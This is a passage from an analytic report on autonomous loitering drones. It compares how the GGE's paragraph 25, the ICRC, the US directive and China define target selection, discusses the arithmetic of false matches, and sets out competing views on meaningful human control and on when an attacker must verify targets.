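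Real weapons can reach much larger areas. Bode and Watts report that current anti-personnel loitering munitions have ranges of 5 to 50 km and can fly for 15 minutes to six hours. A circle with a 5 km radius covers about 79 km², and one with a 50 km radius covers about 7,850 km². A single drone can't search all of the larger circle, but people anywhere inside it may be at risk unless someone has set narrower limits. Some manufacturers also launch these weapons from other aircraft, which extends their reach.

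The same arithmetic explains why Harpy can search for hours with less risk of picking a civilian object. If almost nothing civilian resembles the target, even a large search area produces few false matches. A truck profile has many lookalikes near a town, so strict limits on area and duration, which many proposals for regulation include, would greatly reduce false matches.

### Drones that land and wait

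A quadcopter uses most of its battery to stay in the air. If it lands and stops its motors, it can wait for hours instead of minutes. Russian and Ukrainian crews have landed FPV drones beside roads and ambushed passing vehicles. Fibre-optic control suits this tactic because a drone on the ground is often out of reach of its operator's radio.

Brookings compares loitering munitions to airborne mines, since both are explosives that can react to whatever their sensors detect. It notes that flight time limits how long a loitering munition remains dangerous. A drone that waits on the ground is much less constrained by flight time, which makes it more like a mine. The comparison holds only if a sensor starts the attack.

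An operator who watches the road through the drone's camera is like a soldier lying in ambush with a remote-controlled charge. The operator can let a school bus pass and attack the army truck behind it. A sensor may alert the operator that something is coming, but a person still selects the target as long as the operator then looks and decides whether to attack.

| | Anti-vehicle mine | Parked drone that an operator watches | Parked drone with a sensor trigger |
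|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the attack | Pressure, for example above 150 kg | The operator's command | A match with the target profile |
| What could spare a passing bus | Nothing, if the bus drives over it | The operator's judgement | A profile that excludes buses |
| Where it can strike | Where it lies | Anywhere within flying range | Anywhere within flying range |
| How long it can attack | Often for years | Until the battery runs down | Until the battery runs down |

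A sensor-triggered drone could be more selective than a mine, because a camera can measure more than weight. It also can no longer attack once its battery runs out, although its live warhead remains dangerous to anyone who picks it up. But a mine strikes only where it lies, so an army can record and fence off a minefield, whereas a drone can take off and chase a vehicle into a village.

A drone waiting by a road doesn't have to search a large area to meet many civilians, because the traffic comes to it. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 20 civilian vehicles pass every hour and one military vehicle passes every two hours. With the same 2% error rate and 80% detection rate, ten hours produce:

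false matches = 200 × 0.02 = 4

true matches = 5 × 0.8 = 4

Half the matches are false. If the army knows that civilians no longer use the road, it can expect close to zero false matches, but only if civilians stay off the road for as long as the drone is waiting.

The law on mines already distinguishes weapons that an operator sets off from weapons that their victims set off. Article 36 notes that the Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This definition excludes a charge that a soldier detonates by remote control and a parked drone that attacks only on an operator's command. A parked drone that attacks people when its sensor detects them comes much closer to the definition, though a government might argue that a weapon that flies at its victim is not a mine. The treaty's ban doesn't cover a drone that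 reacts only to vehicles, even civilian ones.

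## How official definitions separate flight autonomy from target selection

According to the ICRC's March 2026 paper, autonomy in navigation or in "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not "of itself" make a weapon autonomous. But if a drone flies its own route, searches for trucks and then locks on to one, the ICRC's definition still covers it because of the search. The paper also sets aside software that only helps people make decisions.

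The ICRC distinguishes autonomous weapons from others by what the user can know at activation. The user of an autonomous weapon can't determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. A planner who stores a coordinate knows where the drone will strike, and an operator who marks a truck knows what it will strike. Someone who sends out a drone to hunt for trucks knows only the kind of object and the general area. The ICRC counts "certain 'loitering' munitions" among the weapons that already work this way or have a mode that does.

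### What paragraph 25 covers

Governments agreed on their own description of lethal autonomous weapon systems in paragraph 25 of the GGE's final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report is not a treaty, and the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the paragraph a working characterization rather than a final definition. He had proposed on the evening of the 4th to "stop the clock", and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the end of the talks in the early hours of the 5th.

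In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari quotes the paragraph, which describes a combination of weapons and technological components operating together. The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The paragraph does not mention flying, navigating or loitering, so a drone that takes off, follows fifty waypoints, circles for an hour and lands has done nothing it describes.

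Before the adoption, the Chair read out the understandings the group had worked from. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. The characterization doesn't depend on a system's primary function or what its makers designed it for.

Some governments had wanted the definition to depend on what a system was designed to do. India proposed replacing "can" with "designed to", and China proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on the afternoon of 31 August, records China's argument that the broader wording would include a device for marking or lighting up targets, because it might kill somebody in extreme circumstances. The Chair replied that armies often use weapons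 for something other than their original purpose, such as the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks.

The Chair's argument is especially strong for small drones. Soldiers now arm many quadcopters that manufacturers designed for filming, so a test based on the designer's purpose would lead to a dispute about each one. A capability test only requires an investigator to establish what the modified aircraft can do.

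The phrase about loss of life also concerns what a system can do. An earlier draft said "with lethal force", and Panama asked whether that would exclude a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb. Pakistan said it could consider the phrase only if it described the force a system can apply, because otherwise nobody could classify a weapon until it had fired. Sub-paragraph B addresses this problem by covering a system even if an army uses it only to injure people or damage objects. A quadcopter that hunts trucks is therefore covered even if the truck is empty, because the drone's explosive charge could kill a driver. Belgium worried that too much emphasis on lethality would leave out cyber weapons and "less than lethal" ones.

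The last phrase refers to a human being "operating the system", which suggests the person running the weapon rather than the engineer who programmed it. It also seems to include supervised weapons. If a soldier watching a screen could stop each attack, but the attack goes ahead when the soldier does nothing, the system can attack without intervention. Czechia objected that the text could automatically include missile defences and systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire, which have very little time to react. Under European civil aviation law, by contrast, a flight operation is not autonomous if a pilot is able to intervene.

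### A chosen target and a category of targets

For every weapon that searches for targets, someone decided what it should look for. If that decision counted as choosing the target, no weapon would be autonomous. Sub-paragraph A of paragraph 25 addresses this problem.

Under the first sentence, a system still counts as autonomous even if a person has designed, programmed or otherwise determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. A drone with the shape of a truck stored in its memory can therefore still count as autonomous. The second sentence excludes a system if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets.

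The wording of the two sentences comes from what delegates read aloud during the final week. Speech recognition software produced the UN's transcripts, which are not official records. In one transcript, Mexico's reading of the second sentence lacks the word "not", which reverses the sentence's meaning. Singapore's reading the next day includes the word, and the Chair's explanation on 4 September agrees with Singapore's version.

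The Chair explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If the system decides what to attack within a category, the first sentence applies. Norway had given more concrete examples on 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript. A vehicle with a particular licence plate is a specific target. "That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is a specific group because its members are together in one place at one time, while enemy vehicles in general are a category.

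Norway took this reasoning further than the Chair did. If an operator picks out three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield, Norway would still treat the weapon as autonomous. This is hard to reconcile with the Chair's emphasis on who determined the targets. It makes more sense as a warning about what happens after the operator chooses the targets, since the weapon has to find each of the scattered soldiers again by itself.

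The word order caused a long dispute. Bangladesh, Panama, Colombia and the ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each target in the group. "Human control should not end with defining a category of targets," the Bangladeshi delegate said. The Chair answered that this would make "group" redundant, because the text could then read "specific target or targets". Mexico, Pakistan and Austria would have been happy with that.

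The difference matters when an operator draws a box around six parked trucks and lets the software pick one. The operator has determined the group but not the individual truck. On the Chair's understanding, this attack falls under the exclusion, even though software makes the final choice. Such weapons are not new. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) discusses munitions that pick targets within a group that people have chosen. If all six trucks are lawful targets and no other vehicle is nearby, it makes little difference to civilians which one the drone hits. The danger is greater if the group has moved since the operator saw it. If a drone is sent after a convoy that was on a road an hour ago, its software may have to identify which vehicles belong to the convoy.

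Brazil, Pakistan and Ireland wanted the exclusion to depend on time as well. Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer the system operates and the further it travels. On 31 August the Chair therefore proposed that people would have to determine the target "and the moment of engagement". The Chair was thinking of systems that lie dormant for a long time after somebody has set their targets, such as a drone parked beside a road.

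Other governments objected that this would include many ordinary weapons. Singapore pointed out that nobody can know exactly when a missile or torpedo will reach a moving target, and India made the same point about cruise missiles. Turkey noted that the addition would turn one condition into two, so loitering munitions and fire-and-forget weapons would fail the test even when a person had designated the target. Israel argued that the essential question is who determines the target.

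Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". Singapore's version would have asked people only to take the anticipated circumstances into account. Brazil rejected that version because it could exclude a weapon whose operators had chosen a target but did not know what would be around it at the time of the attack.

Both sides had a point. Requiring an exact moment would have put a guided missile in the same category as a truck-hunting drone, while a test based only on the target treats a drone that strikes after ten seconds like one that waits all day for the same truck. The understanding that the Chair recorded on 4 September covers who must determine the group of targets but doesn't mention time. Nobody disputed it when the Chair read it out in a formal session, but it was a statement about the paragraph, and governments can still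 contest it in later negotiations.

At the same meeting, Turkey put on record its understanding that paragraph 36D, one of the measures in the report, does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human has already authorized, "including for self-protection and navigation". On navigation, this agrees with the ICRC's definition and with paragraph 25. But a drone might protect itself either by turning away from a threat or by firing at it. Three days earlier, Turkey had also argued that systems need some autonomy "to complete their mission" when communications are degraded. Surveying a road requires only autonomous flight, but finding and destroying trucks also requires the critical functions. Limits that a person authorized in advance may restrict where a drone searches while leaving the choice of target to software.

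### Why the verbs and the word "or" matter

In an August 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Sari calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon system. The GGE nevertheless spent more than a year revising the verbs around "select". The provisional text of November 2024 had "identify and/or select, and engage" (reproduced in Congressional Research Service, 2025), and the draft of 12 May 2025 dropped "identify".

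Delegates argued about restoring "identify" when they met that September. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes how the Chair offered a revised text on the Thursday and the group moved on to wording from the ICRC on the Friday. The word returned in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) of 18 December, which had "identify, select, and engage". The Chair presented the changes to observers in January, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). The three verbs stayed, but the rest of the paragraph remained open until the end. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair asked delegates on 3 September, the day before the adoption, to leave paragraph 25 alone because it "might also still change".

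If either a person or a machine performs each of the three functions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. The wordings use different conjunctions, so each covers a different number of these combinations.

| Wording | Where it appears | Combinations covered | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify, select, **and** engage | GGE drafts from December 2025, and the final report in substance | 1 of 8 | Starting point: a drone that hunts trucks by itself |
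| Select **and** engage | GGE draft of May 2025 | 2 of 8 | A person identifies a group of trucks and software picks one |
| Identify **and/or** select, **and** engage | GGE text of November 2024 | 3 of 8 | Software finds trucks, a person picks one, and the drone attacks it |
| Identify, select, **or** engage | US Senate bill S.4697 | 7 of 8 | A locked-on drone, or software that only points out trucks |

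If a definition joins the three verbs with "and", a government can exclude a weapon by having a person perform any one of the functions, whereas "or" keeps the weapon covered until people perform all three. Bill S.4697 uses "or", and that phrase alone would cover many guided weapons that armies have used for decades, so a definition of this kind depends heavily on its exclusions.

The November 2024 wording had a similar but smaller problem. Taken literally, it covered a drone whose software finds a truck before an operator orders the attack, because the machine identifies and engages the target. Most people would say the operator made the decision to attack.

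Dropping "identify" in May 2025 solved this problem, but the December draft restored the word and created another, because "identify" can mean either recognizing a particular object in a camera image or specifying beforehand what kind of object to look for. Under the second meaning, a government could argue that a person had identified the target by storing its profile, and that the weapon therefore performed only two of the three functions. The December draft ruled out this argument in a new sub-paragraph A, which provided that a system remains within the characterization even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

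The count assumes that people can separate the three functions, which is often difficult. The ICRC's 2016 report treats detecting and identifying as parts of selecting, so the ICRC's two-verb definition covers much the same weapons as the GGE's three-verb definition, and the two can agree on nearly every drone.

### The US directive and higher thresholds

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also uses two verbs. Its definition covers any weapon system that, after activation, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. The directive expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, a survey of the debate, traces the most common definition of these weapons to the directive's original 2012 version.

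The directive places lock-on guidance in a separate category, semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This wording is very close to the GGE's "specific target or specific group of targets". Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and guide the weapon to its target, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack.

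The United States can accept a broad definition partly because its consequences are mild. The directive doesn't prohibit weapons that fit the definition, but it normally requires senior officials to review them. The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) states that armed forces had already used autonomy "sensibly" to identify and select targets and to decide when to engage them. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reported that the US government did not support a ban. A government that wants or expects a ban has more reason to care about which weapons the definition includes.

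China has proposed much higher thresholds. In a 2018 position paper for the GGE, it listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapon systems: enough force to kill, no human intervention throughout the task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn that takes the weapon beyond what people expect. Harpy would not meet all five, since it attacks only radar sources and doesn't learn. A government could support a ban on weapons that fit this description without giving up any weapon it now has. China's wording of August 2026 is less demanding but would still leave out drones designed mainly to destroy vehicles.

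In 2017, British military doctrine described an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". By that standard, a drone that only compares shapes or radar signals with a stored profile is not autonomous, even if it attacks targets without human approval.

Definitions like these can help in planning for future machines. They are much less useful as a basis for rules on current weapons, because the risk of hitting a truck full of refugees doesn't depend on whether the drone understands its orders.

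### Six cases

The table applies four of the definitions to small drones. The column for China uses its proposal of August 2026.

| Case | ICRC | GGE, paragraph 25 | US directive (2023) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot attacks by hand from a hover | No | No | No | No |
| Flight to a preset coordinate | No | No | No | No |
| Lock-on attack that continues after the link fails | No, if it stays on the marked object | No, if it stays on the marked object | No: semi-autonomous | No |
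| Software proposes a target and a person approves it | No | No, if it cannot attack without approval | No: semi-autonomous | No |
| Search by target profile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if designed primarily to kill people |
| Search mode installed but switched off | Unclear | Probably yes | Needs the same review | Only if designed primarily to kill people |

In the first case, the autopilot may make hundreds of corrections a second, but the pilot finds the target, chooses it and releases the weapon. None of the four definitions takes the autopilot into account.

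A drone that flies to a preset coordinate and simply crashes there does not select its target, because people chose the place and the drone cannot choose another. This no longer holds if the drone uses the coordinate only as the starting point for a search.

If the link fails after an operator has marked a truck for a lock-on attack, the operator has still chosen the target, so the attack fits sub-paragraph A's exclusion. Reacquisition after a long gap makes this case harder, because the software may have picked a different truck. A government could still say that a person chose the specific target. Critics could answer that people must have determined the target "to be engaged", and that nobody determined the second truck. The critics' reading seems better, because the government's would let a manufacturer call almost any search a long reacquisition.

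The fourth case depends on whether the drone really needs approval to attack. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes the simple version, in which a computer vision system can draw an operator's attention to notable objects "without having the capacity to respond to those objects autonomously in any way". Many armed drones are less simple. If a drone can already find trucks, lock on and steer itself into them, the only thing that keeps it from attacking alone may be a line of code that waits for the operator's command. If somebody can disable that line with a setting, the drone belongs in the last row.

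Official definitions differ in whether they describe what a weapon can do or what it is doing. The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" targets, and elsewhere as those that "can" do so once activated. It also refers to weapons that "have modes" of this kind, which suggests that a drone might be an autonomous weapon in one mode and not in another. Under the Pentagon's directive, the distinction makes little practical difference, because a weapon with such a mode normally needs the same senior review either way.

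Paragraph 25 appears to make capability the test, but the second sentence of its sub-paragraph A excludes a system when people determine the specific target, which depends on the particular attack. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," the Chair said on 4 September, and a drone with an unused search mode is capable of searching. Suppose a pilot switches the search mode off and steers the drone into a truck by hand. The main paragraph includes this drone because it could have searched for a target, but sub-paragraph A excludes it because the pilot chose the truck.

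One way to reconcile them is to classify each attack separately. The same drone would then count as an autonomous weapon when it finds and attacks targets on its own, but not when a pilot flies it. The alternative is to classify the drone itself and read the exclusion as covering only systems that can't go beyond the targets people give them. The first reading fits the word "when" better. The Chair's emphasis on capability favours the second, as does the fact that a unit can switch the autonomous mode back on in seconds.

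Capability also comes in degrees. One drone may let the operator start the search mode from a menu, while a second has the mode installed but locked with a manufacturer's password. A third may lack the software but be easy to install it on before the next flight. A fourth may have only a camera and a processor powerful enough to run the software. If the fourth counted, so would a large share of camera drones, and the characterization would no longer separate autonomous weapons from ordinary drones. It seems sensible to count only drones with the software already installed. Even then, an update could turn thousands of drones into autonomous weapons overnight without any change to their hardware.

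Bode and Watts found that loitering munitions have a "latent capability", so it matters whether an unused mode makes a weapon autonomous. If it doesn't, an army can buy and distribute such drones without officially owning any autonomous weapons. If it does, many weapons that soldiers have only ever aimed by hand may be autonomous weapons. That would not make every use of them unlawful, since the characterization only determines which systems the report's other paragraphs apply to. France said on 31 August that the law of armed conflict still governs a weapon that falls outside the characterization.

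### Networks of sensors

A drone's ability to select targets may also lie partly outside the drone. One aircraft can film a road, a computer at headquarters can recognize trucks in the footage, and a second aircraft can attack the truck the computer picks. Together the three machines identify, select and engage a target, though none of them performs all three functions alone.

Earlier drafts dealt with such networks through the phrase "functionally integrated". Sari explains in EJIL: Talk! that this limited the system to components with a meaningful link to the weapon. For example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon system, because the battery can fire without the data. The final text replaced the phrase with "operating together". The Chair said that the new phrase had the same meaning but avoided terms that delegations might understand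 differently and that sounded different in different languages. Bangladesh thought the new phrase could create uncertainty about these networks.

In EJIL: Talk!, Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. Engineers normally design a launcher and its missile to work together, whereas parts of a network can cooperate loosely and change roles during an operation. The sensor that finds one target may only confirm the next, so nobody can say in advance which combination of machines makes up the autonomous weapon. Sari adds that, because the test is capability, a literal reading might include individual sensors that *could* contribute to an attack.

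This could have legal consequences for equipment that isn't a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons. If a camera quadcopter counts as a component of an autonomous weapon system, a state may have to include it in this review, along with the computer that analyses its pictures. Sari considers it unclear whether the GGE intended this.

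Paragraph 25 partly rules out the broadest reading because it describes a *combination* that can perform all three functions, so a camera drone on its own doesn't qualify. Australia also said that the group did not intend to cover decision support systems that only provide information to an autonomous weapon. But neither point helps a reviewer decide which combinations to examine when any camera can feed any weapon.

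Brazil and Pakistan supported the phrase "operate together" because it includes systems whose parts are in different places. A definition that covered only the aircraft carrying the explosive would have had a more serious gap. An army could move the recognition software to a computer on the ground, send the drone a stream of coordinates, and describe it as an ordinary aircraft flying to waypoints. That would be accurate for the autopilot, but the software on the ground would be choosing the target.

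## What makes human control meaningful

A drone that cannot strike without a person's approval falls outside the main official definitions of an autonomous weapon. But that person may have only a few seconds to look at a blurred picture. By contrast, a crew that sends a Harpy over an uninhabited valley may have good reason to be confident that anything it hits will be an enemy radar. A weapon's classification therefore doesn't determine how much control people have over it, and since 2013 much of the debate has been about control.

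### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told parliament that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's doctrine was less definite. It described an uncrewed aircraft that watches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let such an aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry considered this legal as long as the system properly assessed the relevant legal principles.

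A month later, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that a promise of "human control" was too weak. Somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in a sense. The organisation called for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, which would require at least the following:

- The operator and planners have adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects and the reason an object has come up as a target.
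- A person starts the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". In its November 2013 *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, Article 36 asked diplomats at what point control over a weapon stops being meaningful.

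The words "individual attacks" limit how much one approval can cover. Article 36 accepts that a single attack may hit several objects, but does not accept that one approval can cover several attacks that each need timely consideration. A quadcopter that dives into one truck makes one attack, but one that dropped grenades on truck after truck all afternoon would need more than a single approval at launch.

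Roff and Moyes (2016) developed the idea in a paper for a CCW meeting, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They start from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not in control. They then set out four elements of control, which the table applies to a quadcopter that hunts for trucks.

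| Element | What it requires | How the quadcopter could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Users can anticipate what the weapon will do, and it fails safely | Its software reacts to a kind of vehicle that nobody tested |
| Accurate information | Users understand the aim, the weapon and the place where it will operate | The commander doesn't know that refugees are using the road |
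| Timely action and intervention | A person starts the attack while the information is still valid, and the attack can be stopped | The crew relies on an old report, and the link fails |
| Accountability | Identifiable people answer for what happens | Nobody recorded who chose the target profile |

Roff and Moyes place the legal judgement at the tactical level, with the people who plan or decide on a particular attack, so a general who orders a campaign does not control each attack in it. Their requirement for timely intervention is looser, because "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days and another machine may intervene. This suits a gun that shoots down incoming rockets, but it could also let an army count an automatic cut-off as human control.

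The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that people must catch failures that the machine's safeguards miss, remain answerable under criminal law, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about life and death. They reject a single standard for all weapons because the control needed depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. They use five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

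| Level | The person's part | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | By default |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that software has selected | By agreed exception, such as a planned attack on a known target |
| 4 | Can veto an attack that software has started | By agreed exception, for defence against objects only |
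| 5 | Sets the mission and has no further part | Only if tight limits on time and area make each targeting decision traceable to a person |

Governments would have to agree on each exception internationally. An interceptor that chases Shahed-type drones might qualify for level 4, since it defends against uncrewed aircraft. The truck-hunting quadcopter would normally need control at level 1 or 2, partly because loitering makes a weapon less predictable.

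This scheme fits the risks better than a uniform rule, but the levels are hard to separate in practice. If software marks three trucks and the pilot picks one, that is level 2. If there is only one truck on the road, the pilot using the same software has a yes-or-no choice, which looks like level 3. The scheme also depends on governments accepting the strict default, and those that want the most freedom to use autonomous weapons have little reason to accept it.

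### The objection that the phrase is vague

The drafts negotiated in Geneva use a related phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that several delegations objected that the phrase is too vague, that governments understand it differently and that it does not clearly reflect an existing rule of law. Changing the adjective would not help much. An Article 36 briefing, quoted in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, treats "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as expressing the same or a similar idea.

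Roff and Moyes reply that governments still have to decide what counts as "meaningful". They offer the four elements as a starting point and expect politics to determine how much of each is enough. The law of war already relies on words that nobody can define with a number, such as "excessive" and "feasible", but military lawyers have decades of cases and manuals to help interpret those words, and very little on control over weapons that choose their own targets.

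Article 36 acknowledged in its 2013 paper that no existing rule explicitly required meaningful human control over every attack, and it accepts that the requirement would add to the law. The British government held at the time that existing law was sufficient. Article 36 answered that if Britain thought the law already ruled out fully autonomous weapons, it should support a treaty that made this explicit, and if Britain thought the law allowed them, a new rule was even more necessary. A government that wants to keep some of these weapons lawful can reject both parts of this argument, but it is then objecting to the restriction itself, and clearer wording would not remove that objection.

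Roff and Moyes give another reason for a separate rule. The law regulates "attacks" without fixing how long an attack may last or how far apart its targets may be. As weapons fly further and select more targets, a government could describe a week of strikes across a province as one attack, covered by a single legal judgement at the start. Requiring human control over each attack at the tactical level is meant to prevent this. The risk is a good reason to want more than a promise to obey the law, but governments would have to agree on what counts as an attack.

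### When a person must judge the target

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The pilot of a hand-flown drone can meet this duty while looking at the target. Lawyers disagree about when the duty must be met if the weapon finds its own target.

The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when the user activates it, and that the user must be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike would be lawful. It reasons that the law places duties on human beings, so one of them has to judge whether an attack is lawful. Because an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention after activation, that judgement has to be made before activation. The ICRC compares this with the CCW's rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

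Since the user can't know which object the weapon will hit, they have to rule out unlawful strikes by limiting the targets, area and duration. The ICRC would regard sending a weapon after troop carriers as an indiscriminate attack in places where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. By this standard, nobody could lawfully launch the truck-hunting quadcopter near a busy road.

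Sari argues that activation is the wrong moment, and divides the duty to verify a target into four parts:

1. Gathering information about the possible target.
2. Assessing how reliable that information is.
3. Characterising the target in law, which means deciding whether it is a military objective.
4. Confirming the individual target, so that the object the weapon is about to hit is the one that has been verified.

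The table follows Sari's analysis of Harpy and the SPICE-250 bomb, and adds a lock-on attack for comparison.

| Part of the duty | Lock-on attack on a marked truck | Harpy | Camera-guided weapon that searches by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Operator | People, then the radar receiver | People, then the camera |
| Assessing reliability | Operator | Software, to a standard that people set | Software, to a standard that people set |
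| Legal characterisation | Operator | People, for the whole category | People, for the whole category |
| Confirming the individual target | Operator | Software | Software |

Nobody can finish the last part before launching a self-selecting weapon, because there is no individual target yet. The same is true of proportionality, because weighing the expected civilian harm from a strike requires knowing where the target is and who is near it.

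In the Lieber Institute article, Sari adds that the ICRC's own paper supports this view. The ICRC requires attackers to keep analysing information during an attack where feasible, and says that advance instructions are not enough. Sari argues that if the attack starts at activation, a weapon that selects its own targets must do the analysis after that. Sari also thinks the ICRC's reasoning would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because it reserves legal judgements to people but leaves no person to make the last one. The ICRC does not draw that conclusion and wants to ban only some autonomous weapons.

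Sari is right about the order of events, but the user may not need to know which object the weapon will pick. Suppose an army knows that every radar in an uninhabited valley belongs to the enemy's air defences, but not how many there are or where they are. Any radar a Harpy finds there is a military objective, and hitting it is very unlikely to harm civilians. The user can therefore make the ICRC's judgement in advance. But if the weapon searches a road network for four hours, the user can only make that judgement by predicting where people will drive. The user then has to rely on the software to tell vehicles apart, as Sari says.

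The charge of inconsistency is only partly fair. The ICRC also wants users to be able to monitor the weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time, so a person could analyse new information after launch. But this doesn't help if the link fails, and it doesn't help much with a weapon like Harpy, which has no camera to show an operator what is next to the radar.

The ICRC has more difficulty distinguishing technical tasks, which a machine may perform, from legal judgements, which it may not. The distinction is workable for Harpy because an air defence radar's signal is nearly enough by itself to settle whether the target is lawful. A camera-guided weapon's software has to tell a rocket launcher from an ice-cream van, and this is hard to call a purely technical task because a mistake can turn a lawful strike into one on a civilian object.

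Sari's position is also hard to implement in software. Countries disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway requires that it is more likely than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Sari thinks the required level should depend on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would cause, so no fixed level is correct. But somebody has to set a certainty threshold in the software before launch, and the software can't adjust it to each case unless it can estimate both the advantage and the possible harm.

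Sari also argues that if people can verify a target more reliably than the machine, they must take part in the verification, other things being equal. If waiting for them would destroy the military advantage, however, the law could allow a capable system to do all the verification. On this reading, an army could check less because it chose a faster weapon. The ICRC counters that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a fibre-optic drone could do the job with a pilot watching until impact, the commander might have to use it. This is especially relevant to small drones, because an army that has autonomous ones will often have piloted ones as well.

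### Three ways to meet duties after launch

Sari proposes three options for duties that arise after someone activates a weapon. The weapon could return control to a person, make the legal assessments itself, or break off any attack that would raise a question it cannot handle.

Returning control to a person slows the attack, which Sari calls operationally self-defeating. That seems too strong for many small drones. A loitering drone that has found a parked truck can circle for another half a minute while somebody looks, though a radar that transmits only briefly may be gone by then. The larger problem is that the person needs a working link and a good enough picture. This option also meets the duty by giving up autonomy, since a drone that always waits for a person is no longer an autonomous weapon.

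If the weapon makes the assessments itself, it has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Sari reports near-universal agreement that this rule is among the hardest to apply and that AI systems cannot yet make the judgement. For a small drone, more capable software would solve only part of the problem, because the drone would also need the relevant information. Its camera can't show whether a family is inside a house, and the value of destroying a particular truck depends on the commander's plans.

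The least technically demanding option is for the drone to break off any attack that requires a proportionality assessment. Near a town, it would then hardly ever attack, because an assessment is required even if the only expected harm is to civilian objects, such as a parked car or a shop window. The drone also has to detect the people or objects at risk. If it recognises a bystander 90% of the time, then out of 50 attacks with a bystander present, five go ahead. A Harpy could not follow such a rule without another sensor.

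This last option resembles the ICRC's proposal to use autonomous weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. Under the ICRC's rule, a person excludes civilians before launch with a map and a time limit, while under Sari's, software excludes them during the flight with a sensor. An army could do both. Sari also accepts that an operator should delegate a verification task only if they can anticipate how the system will perform it and account for it afterwards. The ICRC similarly requires users to be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects. With current technology, both positions are strong reasons not to send a truck-hunting quadcopter to a busy road. Sari's reading could allow a future weapon that could reliably verify its targets among civilians, but the ICRC's proposed treaty would not.

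### Ten seconds to approve a strike

Many armies and manufacturers avoid this dispute by having an operator approve each strike. Whether the operator then controls the strike depends on how much they can see and how long they have. A drone flying at 30 m/s towards a target 300 m away leaves:

300 m ÷ 30 m/s = 10 seconds

The operator can't use all of this time. Suppose the picture arrives half a second late and the command takes another half-second to reach the drone. The drone also needs time to turn away. If it can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s², then moving 10 m off course takes:

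√(2 × 10 ÷ 10) = 1.4 seconds

That leaves about 7.6 seconds to look, understand and decide. The next table gives the time left at other distances and what the operator would see through the 1,000-pixel camera from the earlier lock-on example.

| Distance | Time to impact | Time left to decide | Length of a 6 m truck | Height of a standing person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 16.7 s | 14.3 s | 6 pixels | 2 pixels |
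| 300 m | 10 s | 7.6 s | 10 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 100 m | 3.3 s | 0.9 s | 30 pixels | 8 or 9 pixels |
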